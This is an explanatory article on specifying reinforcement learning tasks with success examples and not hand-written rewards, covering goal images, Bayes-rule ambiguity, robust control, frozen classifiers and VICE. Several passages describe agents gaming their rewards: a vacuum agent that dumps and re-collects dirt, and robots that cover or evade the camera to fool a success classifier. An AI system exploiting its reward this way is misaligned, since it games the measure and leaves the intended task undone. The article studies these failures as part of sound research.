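# Specifying reinforcement learning tasks with a few examples instead of a hand-written reward

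## Rewards, examples and what each tells a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to get the highest numerical score it can. The agent is usually a program that controls a robot or a simulated body. Normally a person writes the rule that computes the score. In the methods described here, the person instead supplies a set of states in which the task is already done, such as photographs of a book standing on a shelf. The agent has to learn from these both what counts as success and how to achieve it. Most of the work is in robotics, where the rule is especially hard to write.

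### The parts of the problem

The running example is putting a book on a shelf. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) gave this task to a real robot arm with seven joints. The arm starts each attempt at a random position, holding the book, and has to slide it into one of several gaps between other books.

The *state* is the situation at one moment, here the positions of the arm, the book and the shelf. The robot can't access the state directly and gets only an *observation*, here a colour camera image of 84 by 84 pixels. An *action* is a small commanded movement of the gripper. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. Between attempts, somebody has to put the book back, which researchers call a *reset*.

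The *reward function* gives each state or action a number. For this task the simplest choice is 1 when the book stands in a gap and 0 otherwise. The agent tries to maximise the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number below 1. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the attempt ends as soon as the book is in. A success 50 steps away is worth 0.99⁵⁰, about 0.61, and one 100 steps away is worth about 0.37, so the agent does better by finishing sooner.

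A *value function* estimates how much of this discounted reward lies ahead. When a book is hovering just in front of a gap, the state has a reward of 0, but its value under a competent policy is close to 1 because success is a few steps away. The value of a state equals its own reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Many algorithms learn by applying this relation repeatedly, which spreads the effect of a success at the end of an attempt back to the first moves. These algorithms take the reward as given, so if it describes the wrong task, the agent will learn the wrong task.

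### Why the reward is hard to write

"The book stands in a gap" is easy to say in English and, in a simulator, easy to program. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) includes a task similar to the bookshelf one, in which a simulated robot earns its main reward once a plate sits inside a rack slot at the desired position and angle. Another task counts a bottle as grasped when it reaches a height of 0.25 metres. The simulator stores these coordinates, so checking them takes a line of code.

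A camera image contains no such coordinates. On a real robot, someone has to build a vision system that finds the book, or fit extra sensors, and repeat the work for each new task. Singh (2019), in *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, mentions that earlier researchers used thermal cameras to track liquids. Others had put accelerometers on doors. This work is expensive and defeats much of the purpose of learning from camera images, which was to avoid hand-built perception. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey of current methods, still regard rewards computed from the underlying state as practical mainly in simulators and specially instrumented settings.

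One way around the problem is to reward something the robot can already measure. Singh and colleagues tried this on a second task, draping a cloth over a box, with a reward based only on the distance between the gripper and a target position. The resulting policy moved the gripper in a straight line to the target but left the cloth in the wrong place.

Even a correct reward of 1 or 0 offers no guidance until the first success, so designers add terms for partial progress. *Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion* (2025) describes a typical reward for a robot hand, of a kind still used in leading work: a weighted sum of terms that guide the hand to the object, give a bonus for lifting it a few centimetres, encourage movement towards the goal and give another bonus for success. Designers have to tune this sum for each task, and each added term is another quantity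 the agent may be able to raise without doing the task.

The standard example is a vacuum cleaner. In a footnote in *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) imagined a cleaning agent judged by how much dirt it cleans up. A clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of a later edition, the agent dumps the dirt it has collected back on the floor and collects it again. The chapter suggests rewarding the clean floor itself, for example with one point per clean square at each time step. More generally, it advises designers to measure what they want in the environment instead of how they think the agent should behave.

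That is good advice, but it is hard to follow because, according to the 1995 footnote, finding out how clean a floor is takes more than weighing dirt. Weighing dirt is easy, but rewarding an agent for it invites the bad behaviour that rewarding cleanliness would avoid. Success examples are an attempt to reward qualities like cleanliness without anyone having to program the measurement. A person who cannot write a test for "clean" can still photograph clean floors. However, a system trained on the photographs may not learn the intended test. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), who use the vacuum cleaner to motivate their own method in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, warn that an agent can exploit a learned classifier just as it can exploit a reward written by hand.

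### Specifying a task with data

Several kinds of data could replace the reward function, including photographs of the finished task. Four are relevant below.

| Data | What the person supplies | What it tells the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal image | One picture of the finished scene | One particular state to reach |
| Success examples | A set of finished states, without the actions that led there | What a finished state looks like, and how much it may vary |
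| Demonstrations | Full records of someone doing the task | The result and at least one route to it |
| Comparisons | Judgements about which of two attempts was better | An ordering of attempts |

The first two rows differ more than they seem to. On a shelf with two free gaps, a single goal image shows the book in one of them, so a robot that tried to match the image exactly would always have to use that gap. Singh and colleagues supplied 80 images that covered both gaps, and their robot learned to use either, usually choosing the nearer one. Many states satisfy the condition the person had in mind, and it takes several examples to convey that the choice of gap doesn't matter. The same is true of Singh's other illustrations, which include pouring a certain amount of wine, folding clothes a certain way and setting a table a certain way.

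Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, gave the problem a name, *example-based control*, and an exact form. Let e be 1 at any step where the task is solved and 0 elsewhere. The agent should choose the policy that maximises

(1 − γ) × [P(e₀ = 1) + γP(e₁ = 1) + γ²P(e₂ = 1) + …],

which is the probability of finding the task solved at a randomly chosen future step, where nearer steps are likelier choices. Up to the constant in front, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a particular reward, namely the probability that a given state counts as success. The difficulty is that nobody tells the agent this probability. It has only a sample of states from occasions when the task was solved, plus its own unlabelled experience. With a single success example the problem shrinks to *goal-conditioned* reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns to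 reach one specified state.

The meaning of "a few" examples varies widely in this literature. Eysenbach and colleagues used 200 per task, and Fu and colleagues used between 500 and 10,000.

### What against how

The most important distinction for what follows is between success examples and demonstrations. A success example shows what the result looks like, while a demonstration also shows how to get there. For the bookshelf, a success example is a photograph of the book in place, which the person can take after putting the book there by hand. To give a demonstration, the person must take the robot through the whole motion, by pushing the arm or steering it remotely, while the system records every state and usually every action. Singh and colleagues consider this a real burden on the user. They also object in principle, because an agent that has been shown the solution is no longer discovering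 one.

The objection is weaker when the hard part is discovering how to do the task. If the gripper would almost never get the book into a gap by accident, a record of the route is very valuable. Success examples don't contain that record, so the agent has to find the whole route by trial and error.

A demonstration can be turned into a success example by keeping only its last frame. But an algorithm built for one kind of data will not necessarily work with the other. Eysenbach and colleagues' method, which learns values straight from success examples, failed when they gave it complete expert demonstrations. This is unsurprising, because the method treats every state in its example set as one where the task is solved, and the task is unsolved in most states of a demonstration.

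Comparisons require less skill than demonstrations, but possibly more patience. Singh and colleagues note that an earlier study of learning from human preferences, by Paul Christiano and colleagues, needed about a thousand judgements and tens of millions of time steps in simulation. Their own robot needed between 25 and 75 yes-or-no labels, over at most 25,000 steps. The tasks were different and the robot also had its 80 images to start from, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Singh and colleagues add that early in training it may be hard to tell which of two attempts is better, because both are so poor. Zhang and colleagues describe comparisons as easier to collect than accurate scores, and both views can be right. It is easier to say which attempt got further than to say that one is 40% complete, and often easier still to say whether the book is on the shelf.

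By 2026, the most common way to state a robot's goal to a learned reward was an instruction in ordinary language rather than any of these four. Zhang and colleagues find that most models that score a robot's progress take one. Instructions are easy to write but can leave out physical detail that a picture would show. Pictures have to be selected by someone, and they can mislead a model when the viewpoint or layout changes. Large pretrained models have not solved the reward problem either. In *RoboReward*, Lee and Wagenmaker (2026) trained vision-language models to score robot behaviour. On real robots, the larger model led to better learning than Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 did, but not as good as learning from rewards given by people.

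Learning from a few examples can mean learning from individual success states or from full demonstrations, so readers need to check which a paper uses. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) describes learning rewards from very little data, but that data is a handful of demonstrations, each showing the task from start to finish. By its account, an earlier system needed more than 200 hours of data for tasks such as folding T-shirts. *Dream2Reward* (2026) needs no failures, but it does need whole successful demonstrations, because its reward scores each change from one moment to the next and isolated end states contain no such changes. Other methods combine success states with a few demonstrations.

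### Where the idea came from

An older, related approach is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which Stuart Russell formulated in 1998 as the problem of finding the reward function that an expert appears to be maximising, given a record of the expert's behaviour. As *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts, Ng and Russell showed in 2000 that the problem has many degenerate solutions, including a reward that is the same everywhere, and in 2008 Ziebart and colleagues proposed using maximum entropy to choose among the candidates. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) describes the next step, adversarial imitation, in which one network learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's while the policy learns to make the two indistinguishable. Fu and colleagues kept this adversarial training in their method, VICE. In their account, inverse reinforcement learning needs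 whole demonstrations because it assumes that the expert is succeeding at every time step. VICE instead assumes that success has to happen only once, so it can use states from the moment of success as its examples.

### The advantages claimed for examples

Three practical claims for using examples recur. *Recursive Classification* (Eysenbach, 2021) makes the first two, that people without expertise could teach robots new tasks because they wouldn't need to program or know how to design rewards, and that nobody would have to install sensors. The third is that the person giving the examples need not be able to do the task. Eysenbach writes that they can be quite bad at it, provided they can later pick out the moments when it worked. They might use two hands where the robot has one arm, or find suitable pictures on the internet.

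Early experiments support these claims unevenly. The claim about sensors has the most direct support, because the bookshelf robot learned with only a camera, although it needed a person to answer questions during training. Eysenbach and colleagues' main results are weaker evidence for this claim because they come from simulated tasks in which the agent received the simulator's state readings, and they report that their method struggled with harder tasks from images. Returns on simulated tasks cannot settle the claim about non-experts, because it concerns people. Someone who cannot do the task can still photograph the result, since photographing a nail in a board does not require knowing how a one-armed robot should hammer it in. But someone still has to make or find enough such boards, and choose them so that the agent does not mistake an incidental feature of the photographs for the goal.

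## Choosing the examples and knowing what they leave undetermined

Before a robot can learn from examples of a shelved book, someone has to decide what each example records and how many to collect. Even a large, careful collection doesn't show how often the person who made the examples failed.

### What to record

In simulation, an example can be a list of numbers, an image, or both. Fu and colleagues recorded joint angles and coordinates for a four-legged robot and used overhead images of 64 by 64 pixels for a maze. For an arm pushing a cylinder, they combined images of the same size with the arm's joint angles and velocities.

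If each example is a list of positions, the person can leave out whatever doesn't matter. An image includes everything in view, such as the lighting and the gripper's position, so the person has to vary the irrelevant things to show that they don't matter. For the task of clearing an object off a table, Eysenbach and colleagues deleted the object from the simulated scene and put the gripper in a random position each time. In most of their other tasks, they fixed the gripper's position. Their examples of an open drawer all have the gripper touching the handle. This isn't a problem if the robot opens the drawer by its handle, but someone who wanted the robot to let go afterwards would need different examples.

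A single goal can cover many states if it records only part of each state. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained teams of agents to fight battles in a version of StarCraft II. A team can win with the surviving units almost anywhere, so the researchers reduced each state to the total health of the enemy units and set the goal to zero. This works well when a simulator supplies that number. With only a camera, the number would have to be estimated from images, which brings back the measurement problem that examples were supposed to avoid. Nimonkar and colleagues also acknowledge that some tasks are hard to express as goals, and that two encodings of the same task can lead to slightly different learning.

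### One goal or a set

A single goal picture would tie the bookshelf robot to one gap, while a set leaves it free to use either. The difference lies in what the agent maximises. Let ρ(s) be the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state s. With a single goal picture s*, the agent maximises ρ(s*). With a set of examples, it maximises

Σ ρ(s) × P(success | s),

where the sum runs over all states, so each gap adds its own term. A set can rule out smaller details in the same way. If the book leans a little differently in each picture, no particular angle can be part of the task.

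Strictly, 80 pictures of two gaps specify those two gaps plus whatever the trained model treats as similar, not "any empty slot". Nobody can be sure in advance that this includes a third gap. Eysenbach and colleagues tested a mild case of such generalisation. Their simulated arm learned to reach for an object even though the object's size changed at every attempt and the arm could therefore never reproduce any of its example images.

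### How far one goal can go

Some tasks have only one finished state, or nearly so, and for these a single example can be enough. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave a simulated robot arm one observation of the finished state in each of three tasks: putting a lid on a box, moving a block from one bin to another and inserting a peg in a hole. A fourth task was to get through a spiral maze. The agent received no reward, demonstrations or easier goals to practise on.

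The method, a form of *contrastive reinforcement learning*, trains two neural networks. The first, φ, turns a state and an action into a vector (a list of numbers), and the second, ψ, does the same for a possible future state. Training raises the product φ(s, a)·ψ(f) when state f followed state s and action a in the agent's experience, and lowers it for future states drawn at random. After training, the product estimates, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely f is after action a in state s than in general. The policy then chooses actions that give a high product when f is the goal. Failed attempts are useful too, because each contains many pairs of earlier and later states.

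Earlier versions of the method needed a person to supply practice goals ranging from easy to hard. Liu and colleagues dropped these and had the agent pursue the single hard goal in every attempt. They had expected this to work badly, since the agent's estimates for a goal it has never reached should be meaningless.

Training with a single goal worked better than training with graded goals on all four tasks. A random policy never succeeded in 600,000 attempts at each arm task or 400,000 attempts at the maze. The single-goal agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 attempts with the lid, 9,329 with the block, 15,895 with the peg and 11,724 in the maze. It also did much better than soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, even with a hand-written reward for partial progress added to soft actor-critic.

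The goal did not specify how to do the task. In the bin task, one training run produced a policy that pushed the block against the wall of the bin and flicked it across. Another produced a policy that usually picked the block up and dropped it gently. Both reach the goal, but the difference would matter if the object were fragile, such as a wine glass. Adding more example end states would not have specified which method to use.

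Liu and colleagues couldn't explain why the agent explored so well, but *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. It shows that, under an assumption about how training aligns the vectors, the policy in effect maximises a hidden reward, the similarity ψ(s)·ψ(g) between each state s it visits and the goal g. At first, nearly every state has a high similarity to the goal. As the agent visits states without finding the goal, training lowers their similarity, so the agent moves on to states it hasn't tried. Once it finds the goal, similarity rises along the successful path and the agent repeats that path.

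They tested this in a maze by giving one patch of floor the same vector as the goal. The agent often made a detour through the patch, even in attempts where it went on to reach the real goal. This supports the explanation. It also shows that the agent seeks states that resemble the goal in its learned representation, which may not be the resemblance the person had in mind. The experiments covered only mazes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, so they did not test whether the same thing happens when a robot handles objects.

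Nimonkar and colleagues found similar exploration in teams. In four of their five main battle settings, only the goal-reaching method won at all, although the other methods received a reward of 1 for each victory. In the fifth, it won about three times as often as the best alternative.

Shen, Chuck and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction* that contrastive methods often struggle when robots have to handle objects. They say this is because a robot's actions have no effect on an object until the two touch, and then the effect is abrupt. Most pairs of earlier and later states come from before or after the contact, so the networks train on few examples of the contact itself. The researchers changed the sampling to favour states near contact, which raised performance by about 20% on average in simulation. On a real air hockey table,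 success at hitting goals rose from 25% to 60%. But their sampling rule needs the distance between robot and object, and a rough idea of the distance at which contact happens. A photograph of the goal doesn't supply this information directly.

This doesn't remove the need for a set of examples in the bookshelf task, because each object in Liu and colleagues' three robot-arm tasks had one predetermined place.

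### How many examples

Researchers have used anywhere from one to thousands of success examples per task, and the number has not fallen steadily over time. *PAKT* (2026), which trains a separate success classifier for each task before the robot starts learning, is a recent paper with a high number. The table gives the numbers.

| Year | Work | Success examples per task | What each one records |
|---|---|---|---|
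| 2018 | Fu and colleagues | 500, 1,000 and 10,000 | Positions for the walking robot, images for the maze, images and joint readings for the pushing arm |
| 2019 | Singh and colleagues | 10 in simulation, 80 on a real robot | Images |
| 2021 | Eysenbach and colleagues | 200 | Simulator readings, or images in three tasks |
| 2024 | Liu and colleagues | 1 | One observation of the goal |
| 2026 | *PAKT* | About 1,500, plus about 3,000 failures | Images |

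The drop between 2018 and 2019 has a clear cause. Fu and colleagues' method relied entirely on the examples it had at the start, while Singh and colleagues let the robot ask a person for a few more labels during training. (Singh and colleagues put the earlier method's usual requirement at about 50,000 images, well above the most that Fu and colleagues report using.)

Some tasks needed fewer than 200 examples. Eysenbach and colleagues got comparable results with 100 for reaching, 20 for pushing an object and one for opening a drawer. The number may depend on how much the finished states vary, though the experiment didn't test this. The difficulty of the movement can't explain the order, because reaching took the most examples and is mechanically the easiest of the three.

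Collecting *PAKT*'s 1,500 examples takes less work than it sounds. An operator steers the robot remotely and holds down a button while the task is complete, and every video frame recorded meanwhile becomes a success example. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the 1,500 probably show far fewer separate placements. The operators also staged near misses, such as a memory module only partly inserted or touching the wrong slot. The count is therefore high partly because the classifier has to learn fine distinctions before reinforcement learning begins and isn't corrected afterwards.

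*DASIP* (2025) trained small image classifiers to judge how difficult a robot's current situation was, not whether the task was done. Accuracy levelled off at 200 to 300 images per task. This suggests that a few hundred images can be enough to classify ordinary camera views. It is weaker evidence about how many images a reward classifier needs, because training will push an agent towards the unusual views that the classifier gets wrong.

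The largest recent collections cover many tasks. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) trained one general reward model on more than 35 million samples from about 3,400 hours of video. Lee and Wagenmaker automatically relabelled and shortened recordings of successful attempts, which added 54,135 examples of failure and partial progress to their data. Someone using such a model may not need to supply any examples for a new task, but only because other people have already supplied many for other tasks.

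### The missing frequencies

Even an unlimited supply of examples would leave one quantity open. Eysenbach and colleagues use Bayes' rule to write the probability that a state s counts as success:

P(success | s) = p_U(s | success) × p_U(success) / p_U(s)

The subscript U refers to the user who supplied the examples. The first term, p_U(s | success), is the share of the examples that show state s, which can be counted. The second, p_U(success), is how often the user succeeded overall. It is unknown, but it multiplies the figure for every state by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The difficulty is p_U(s), how often the user was in state s whether or not the task was done, because the examples include only successes.

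Suppose the person kept a photograph only if the book stayed up, and that of the 80 kept, 60 show the book in the left slot and 20 in the right. A book can look properly placed in a photograph and still be loose enough to fall out, so a state that looks right may count as success only some of the time. Two different histories would produce this collection.

| What the person did | P(success \| left slot) | P(success \| right slot) |
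|---|---|---|
| 60 attempts at the left slot, 20 at the right | 0.75 × 1 / 0.75 = 1 | 0.25 × 1 / 0.25 = 1 |
| 60 attempts at each slot | 0.75 × ⅔ / 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 × ⅔ / 0.5 = ⅓ |

In the first history, every attempt worked, and the person used the left slot more. In the second, 80 of 120 attempts worked, and the right slot is unreliable. If both slots always work, the robot should use the nearer one. If the right slot works a third of the time and the discount factor is 0.99, the robot should take up to 109 extra steps to reach the left one, since 0.99¹⁰⁹ is still just over a third. Collecting 8,000 photographs in the same proportions would not distinguish the two cases.

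### Assuming that the person and the robot visit the same states

The algorithm can fill in the missing frequencies from the robot's record of every state it has visited, by assuming that the person visited each state as often as the robot did. Eysenbach and colleagues build their main method on this assumption, and they point out that earlier methods, including those of Fu and colleagues and of Singh and colleagues, rely on it without stating it.

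Under this assumption, the same photographs can appear to specify different tasks, depending on where the robot has been. The photographs show the left slot three times as often as the right. If the robot's data do too, both slots are rated equally good. If its data contain the two slots equally often, the right slot is rated a third as good as the left.

Eysenbach and colleagues give an example in which this goes wrong. A person tidying a room usually puts things on a shelf at eye level, while a robot mostly handles the shelves near the ground. Suppose 60 of 80 examples show the high shelf and 20 show the low one, while 10% of the robot's own states with an object on a shelf involve the high shelf and 90% involve the low one. The high shelf then gets a rating of 0.75/0.1 = 7.5, and the low shelf gets 0.25/0.9, or about 0.28. The robot would treat the high shelf as about 27 times better,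 even though the person may have used it only because it was easier to reach. The problem may be smaller in practice, because Eysenbach and colleagues report that their method still succeeded in cases that broke the assumption.

### Planning for the worst case

The alternative is to assume nothing about p_U(s) and choose the policy that does best under the least favourable possibility. Eysenbach and colleagues call this *robust example-based control*. Write q(s) for the share of the examples that show state s. Leaving out the constant p_U(success), a policy's score is

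Σ ρ(s) q(s) / p_U(s).

For any given policy, the worst case is the p_U that makes this sum smallest. The frequencies p_U(s) have to add up to 1, and under that constraint the minimum occurs where ρ(s)q(s)/p_U(s)² is the same for every state. That means p_U(s) is proportional to √(ρ(s)q(s)). Putting this back into the sum gives a worst-case score of

[Σ √(ρ(s)q(s))]².

The *squared Hellinger distance* is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Between ρ and q it is

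H² = Σ (√ρ(s) − √q(s))² = 2 − 2 Σ √(ρ(s)q(s)),

where the second step uses the fact that ρ and q each add up to 1. A higher worst-case score therefore always goes with a smaller distance, and the best policy is the one whose own distribution of states comes closest to that of the examples. (The derivation doesn't check that the implied probabilities of success stay below 1, so the scores are useful for ranking policies but are not success rates.)

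The shelf example shows how this affects behaviour. Suppose again that 60 of the examples show the object on the high shelf and 20 show it on the low shelf. Suppose also that a robot that always uses the low shelf spends 80% of its discounted time with the object in place, while one that always uses the high shelf spends only 20%, because the high shelf takes much longer to reach.

| Policy | Worst-case score |
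|---|---|
| Always the high shelf | 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 |
| Always the low shelf | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 |
| Low shelf in 4 of 7 attempts, high shelf in the other 3 | 0.35 |

The mixed policy in the last row is the best available. Because of the square root, a little time at a rarely used shelf adds more to the score than the same time at one the robot already uses often. Under the earlier assumption, the robot would always use the high shelf, since a rating 27 times higher outweighs a fourfold loss of time. If it were told that both shelves were equally acceptable, it would always use the low one.

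Eysenbach and colleagues argue that a policy which covers many of the examples will keep working if some of them turn out to be mislabelled. This is an advantage when the examples are unreliable. But if the person would have been happy with either shelf, the robot still takes the slow option in three attempts out of seven. Under the robust approach, the robot is less free to choose the easiest success, and that freedom was a main reason for supplying a set of examples instead of a single goal.

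There is little experimental evidence for the robust approach. In a simple two-dimensional navigation task with two groups of success states, Eysenbach and colleagues trained their ordinary method on a fixed, evenly spread data set, and the agent went straight to the nearer group. When they let it keep collecting data with its current policy, it learned to visit both. Their explanation is that a success state the agent visits often becomes common in its data, which lowers that state's rating in the next round. So an algorithm built on the first assumption can move towards robust behaviour just by collecting new data. They also prove that a robust policy can be a stable end point of this process, but only if some policy could spend all its time in success states. They call this result quite weak, and it doesn't show that training will reach such a policy.

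A person can avoid much of the problem by recording failures too. In the bookshelf example, 40 failed attempts at the right slot would be enough to tell the two histories apart. *PAKT*'s operators do keep their failures, but to reduce false positives. They staged many of the near misses, so their records don't show how often each kind of placement would fail in ordinary use.

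## Training a classifier on the examples and using it as the reward

Labelled successes and failures are enough to train a *success classifier*, a neural network that estimates the probability that a given state counts as success. The agent can then use this estimate as its reward instead of a hand-written one. The weakness is that the agent will look for states that the classifier scores highly, even if the task is not done there.

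### Freezing the classifier

In the simplest procedure, a person labels a set of states as successes or failures. The classifier trains on them, with a loss of −log p for each success and −log(1 − p) for each failure, where p is its output. After that its weights stay fixed, and the agent does ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward

r(s) = log p(success | s).

This reward is never positive. It is 0 when the output is 1, about −0.7 when the output is 0.5 and −4.6 when it is 0.01, so the agent gets the highest total reward by quickly reaching states with an output near 1 and staying there. Singh and colleagues note that the logarithm often rises smoothly as the agent gets closer to the goal, which gives it some guidance.

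The classifier produces an output for every possible image, including images unlike any in its training data. Suppose the failures for the bookshelf task show the book on the floor, in mid-air and lying on top of other books, but none shows the gripper covering the camera. Training hasn't constrained the output for that image, so it could be 0.98. The policy moves almost at random early on, and eventually the gripper covers the camera. The reward there is −0.02 per step, compared with −4.6 for a typical failure, so the algorithm makes the actions that led there more likely. Through the value function, earlier moves also get credit, until the arm heads for the camera at the start of every attempt. The policy may keep doing this even after it shelves the book by chance. If the classifier outputs only 0.95 for a real success, the reward is −0.05, slightly lower than for covering the camera.

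This is *classifier exploitation*, and high accuracy on a test set gives little protection against it. If one reachable state in 10,000 is a false positive, a test on a few hundred photographs will probably miss it, but reinforcement learning searches for exactly the states where the classifier's output is highest.

Singh shows a robot that had to push a green object onto a red marker. It found a peculiar arm movement for which the classifier's output was 1.0, and the object never reached the marker. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, found similar behaviour with reward models trained on scored states. A simulated walker held a walking pose without moving. A simulated arm dropped the object it had to lift and moved its gripper out of the camera's view, and in a stacking task it hid all the objects from the camera. On a real robot, Singh and colleagues tested frozen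 classifiers on pushing a mug, draping a cloth and shelving a book, with ten trials each, and none of the trials succeeded. (The success rates alone don't reveal how much of this was exploitation.)

Adding more failures helps, but Singh and colleagues argue that only a set covering the whole state space would rule out exploitation. Researchers still freeze classifiers, as *PAKT* does in 2026 with the thousands of failures and staged near misses described above. Near misses address mistakes an operator can foresee, but not unforeseen ones such as the gripper covering the camera.

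### Rewards as the probability of an event

Fu and colleagues' method, VICE (variational inverse control with events), takes its failures from the policy's own experience. It builds on *control as inference*, which turns the choice of actions into a problem in probability. Let e be 1 at any step where the event the person wants happens, such as the book standing in a gap, and 0 otherwise. The reward is then the logarithm of the event's probability:

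r(s, a) = log p(e = 1 | s, a).

Any bounded reward can take this form once a constant is added to make its maximum 0. One can then get a policy by inferring which action the agent probably took, given that the event happened, instead of looking for the action that earns the most reward. Fu and colleagues stress that the agent never has to observe the event and only needs an estimate of its probability.

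An attempt has many steps, so "the event happened" can mean several things. Fu and colleagues distinguish three *queries*, called ALL, AT and ANY. For each query, Q(s, a) is the log probability that the rest of the attempt satisfies it after the agent takes action a in state s. V(s) = log ∫ exp Q(s, a) da is the corresponding value before the agent picks an action, and the policy picks action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Below, s′ is the next state and E is an average over the possible next states.

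Under ALL, the event should happen at every step:

Q(s, a) = log p(e = 1 | s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)].

The event has to happen now and at every later step, so the probabilities multiply and their logarithms add. The result is ordinary reinforcement learning with a bonus for varied actions, and it suits tasks such as balancing on a unicycle or never hitting another car.

Under AT, the event should happen at one chosen step, such as the last. The equation is the same, except that the first term appears only at that step.

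Under ANY, the event should happen at least once:

Q(s, a) = log( p(e = 1 | s, a) + p(e = 0 | s, a) × E[exp V(s′)] ).

The event has to happen now or, if it doesn't, later. This is closest to what people usually mean by completing a task.

The queries can lead to different behaviour. Suppose the event has a probability of 0.5 at each of three steps on one route, and probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.95 on another.

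| Query | Steady route | Late route |
|---|---|---|
| ALL | 0.5³ = 0.125 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.0095 |
| AT step 3 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| ANY | 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875 | 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 ≈ 0.96 |

Under ALL, the agent should take the steady route, even though no step on it scores very high with the classifier. Under the other two, it should accept two low-scoring steps to get one high-scoring step.

Fu and colleagues looked for this difference using event probabilities they had set by hand. When a simulated arm threw a block at a goal, the block came closer under ANY (0.25) than under ALL (0.36), while its average distance was almost the same (0.61 and 0.59). This fits the expected pattern, but there were only five runs, and the results varied by about 0.2 between them. A second test, with a running robot, is harder to use because its reported minimum distance under ALL (2.01) is larger than its reported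 average (1.33), which is impossible if both figures describe the same runs.

The equations are also too optimistic when outcomes are partly random, because they average exp V rather than V, which lets lucky outcomes dominate. An action that leads to a value of 0 one time in ten and −10 otherwise gets about −2.3, although its average is −9. Reasoning backwards from success in effect treats lucky outcomes as more likely than they are. Fu and colleagues therefore train the policy with a *variational* version, which keeps the environment's true odds. It maximises the expected return for the chosen query plus the policy's *entropy*, the average of −log π(a | s), which measures how varied the policy's actions are.

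### The policy's own states as negatives

The event probability still has to come from the success examples. VICE learns it by repeating a loop:

1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions.
2. Train the classifier to tell the success examples, labelled 1, from the recorded states, labelled 0.
3. Update the policy to make the event more likely, according to the updated classifier and the chosen query.

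The images the policy produces serve as negatives, so nobody has to supply examples of failure. If the arm learns to cover the camera, images of the covered camera become negatives in the next round, the classifier's output for them falls, and the policy no longer gains reward by covering it. A false positive can persist only while the policy doesn't visit it. This is the adversarial training used in imitation learning, with success examples in place of the expert's behaviour.

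The classifier, which this literature usually calls a *discriminator*, has a special form:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)].

Here f is the network that learns, and π(a | s) is the probability that the current policy picks action a in state s. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies. Subtracting D from 1 gives

1 − D = π / (exp(f) + π),

and dividing D by this cancels the shared denominator:

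D / (1 − D) = exp(f) / π.

Taking logarithms gives

log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π.

The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so the policy maximises f plus entropy. Under ALL, this is the control-as-inference objective with f in place of log p(e = 1 | s, a). Including π in the classifier accounts for the policy's preference for each action, so f only has to represent how likely the event is.

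Singh and colleagues cite the result that f equals log p(e = 1 | s, a) once training converges. In their appendix, Fu and colleagues treat this equality as approximate, because the derivation assumes that the negatives come from a fixed reference distribution of states. The real negatives come from the states the policy visits, so they are biased. The formula also needs an action for each success example, which a photograph doesn't have, so Singh and colleagues' later off-policy version samples one from the current policy.

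Fu and colleagues compared VICE with two alternatives: a frozen classifier trained on successes and an equal number of failures from a random policy, and a true success signal of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The tasks were the maze, the arm pushing a cylinder (the "pusher") and the four-legged robot (the "ant"), which had to crawl to a goal 3 metres away. The table gives the average final distance to the goal over five runs, under the ALL query.

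| Task | Frozen classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pusher | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The ant barely moved with the frozen classifier, and under ANY it finished at 3.93, further from the goal than it started. VICE did about as well under ANY as under ALL on every task.

VICE also beat the true signal on two tasks, even though the true signal is correct by definition. This is probably because a signal of 1 or 0 gives the agent no guidance before its first success, while a learned reward can vary outside the goal region too. At first all the negatives lie near the start, so the classifier rates a state a little closer to the goal as slightly more like an example and gives it a slightly higher reward. As the policy advances, the negatives move closer to the goal, and the classifier's boundary must move closer too.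 On the pusher task, VICE did about as well as a hand-written reward based on the distances from arm to block and from block to goal. The maze result also fits this explanation, because there the agent found the true signal easily and did better with it.

The pusher result is more reliable than the ant result because the gap between 0.09 and 0.17 is much larger than the variation between runs. With the true signal, the ant's distance varied by 1.35 around an average of 1.61.

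*Self-Improving Robots* (2023), which used a VICE classifier on a real robot, warns that if the classifier separates the goal states from the policy's states too accurately, the reward can become sparse and give the policy little guidance. Its remedies included training the classifier on blended pairs of images and on random crops, which makes the boundary less sharp.

### When successes carry the label of failure

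VICE labels every state the policy visits as a negative. Once the policy succeeds at the task, those states include books standing properly in gaps, so the classifier is trained on nearly identical images with opposite labels.

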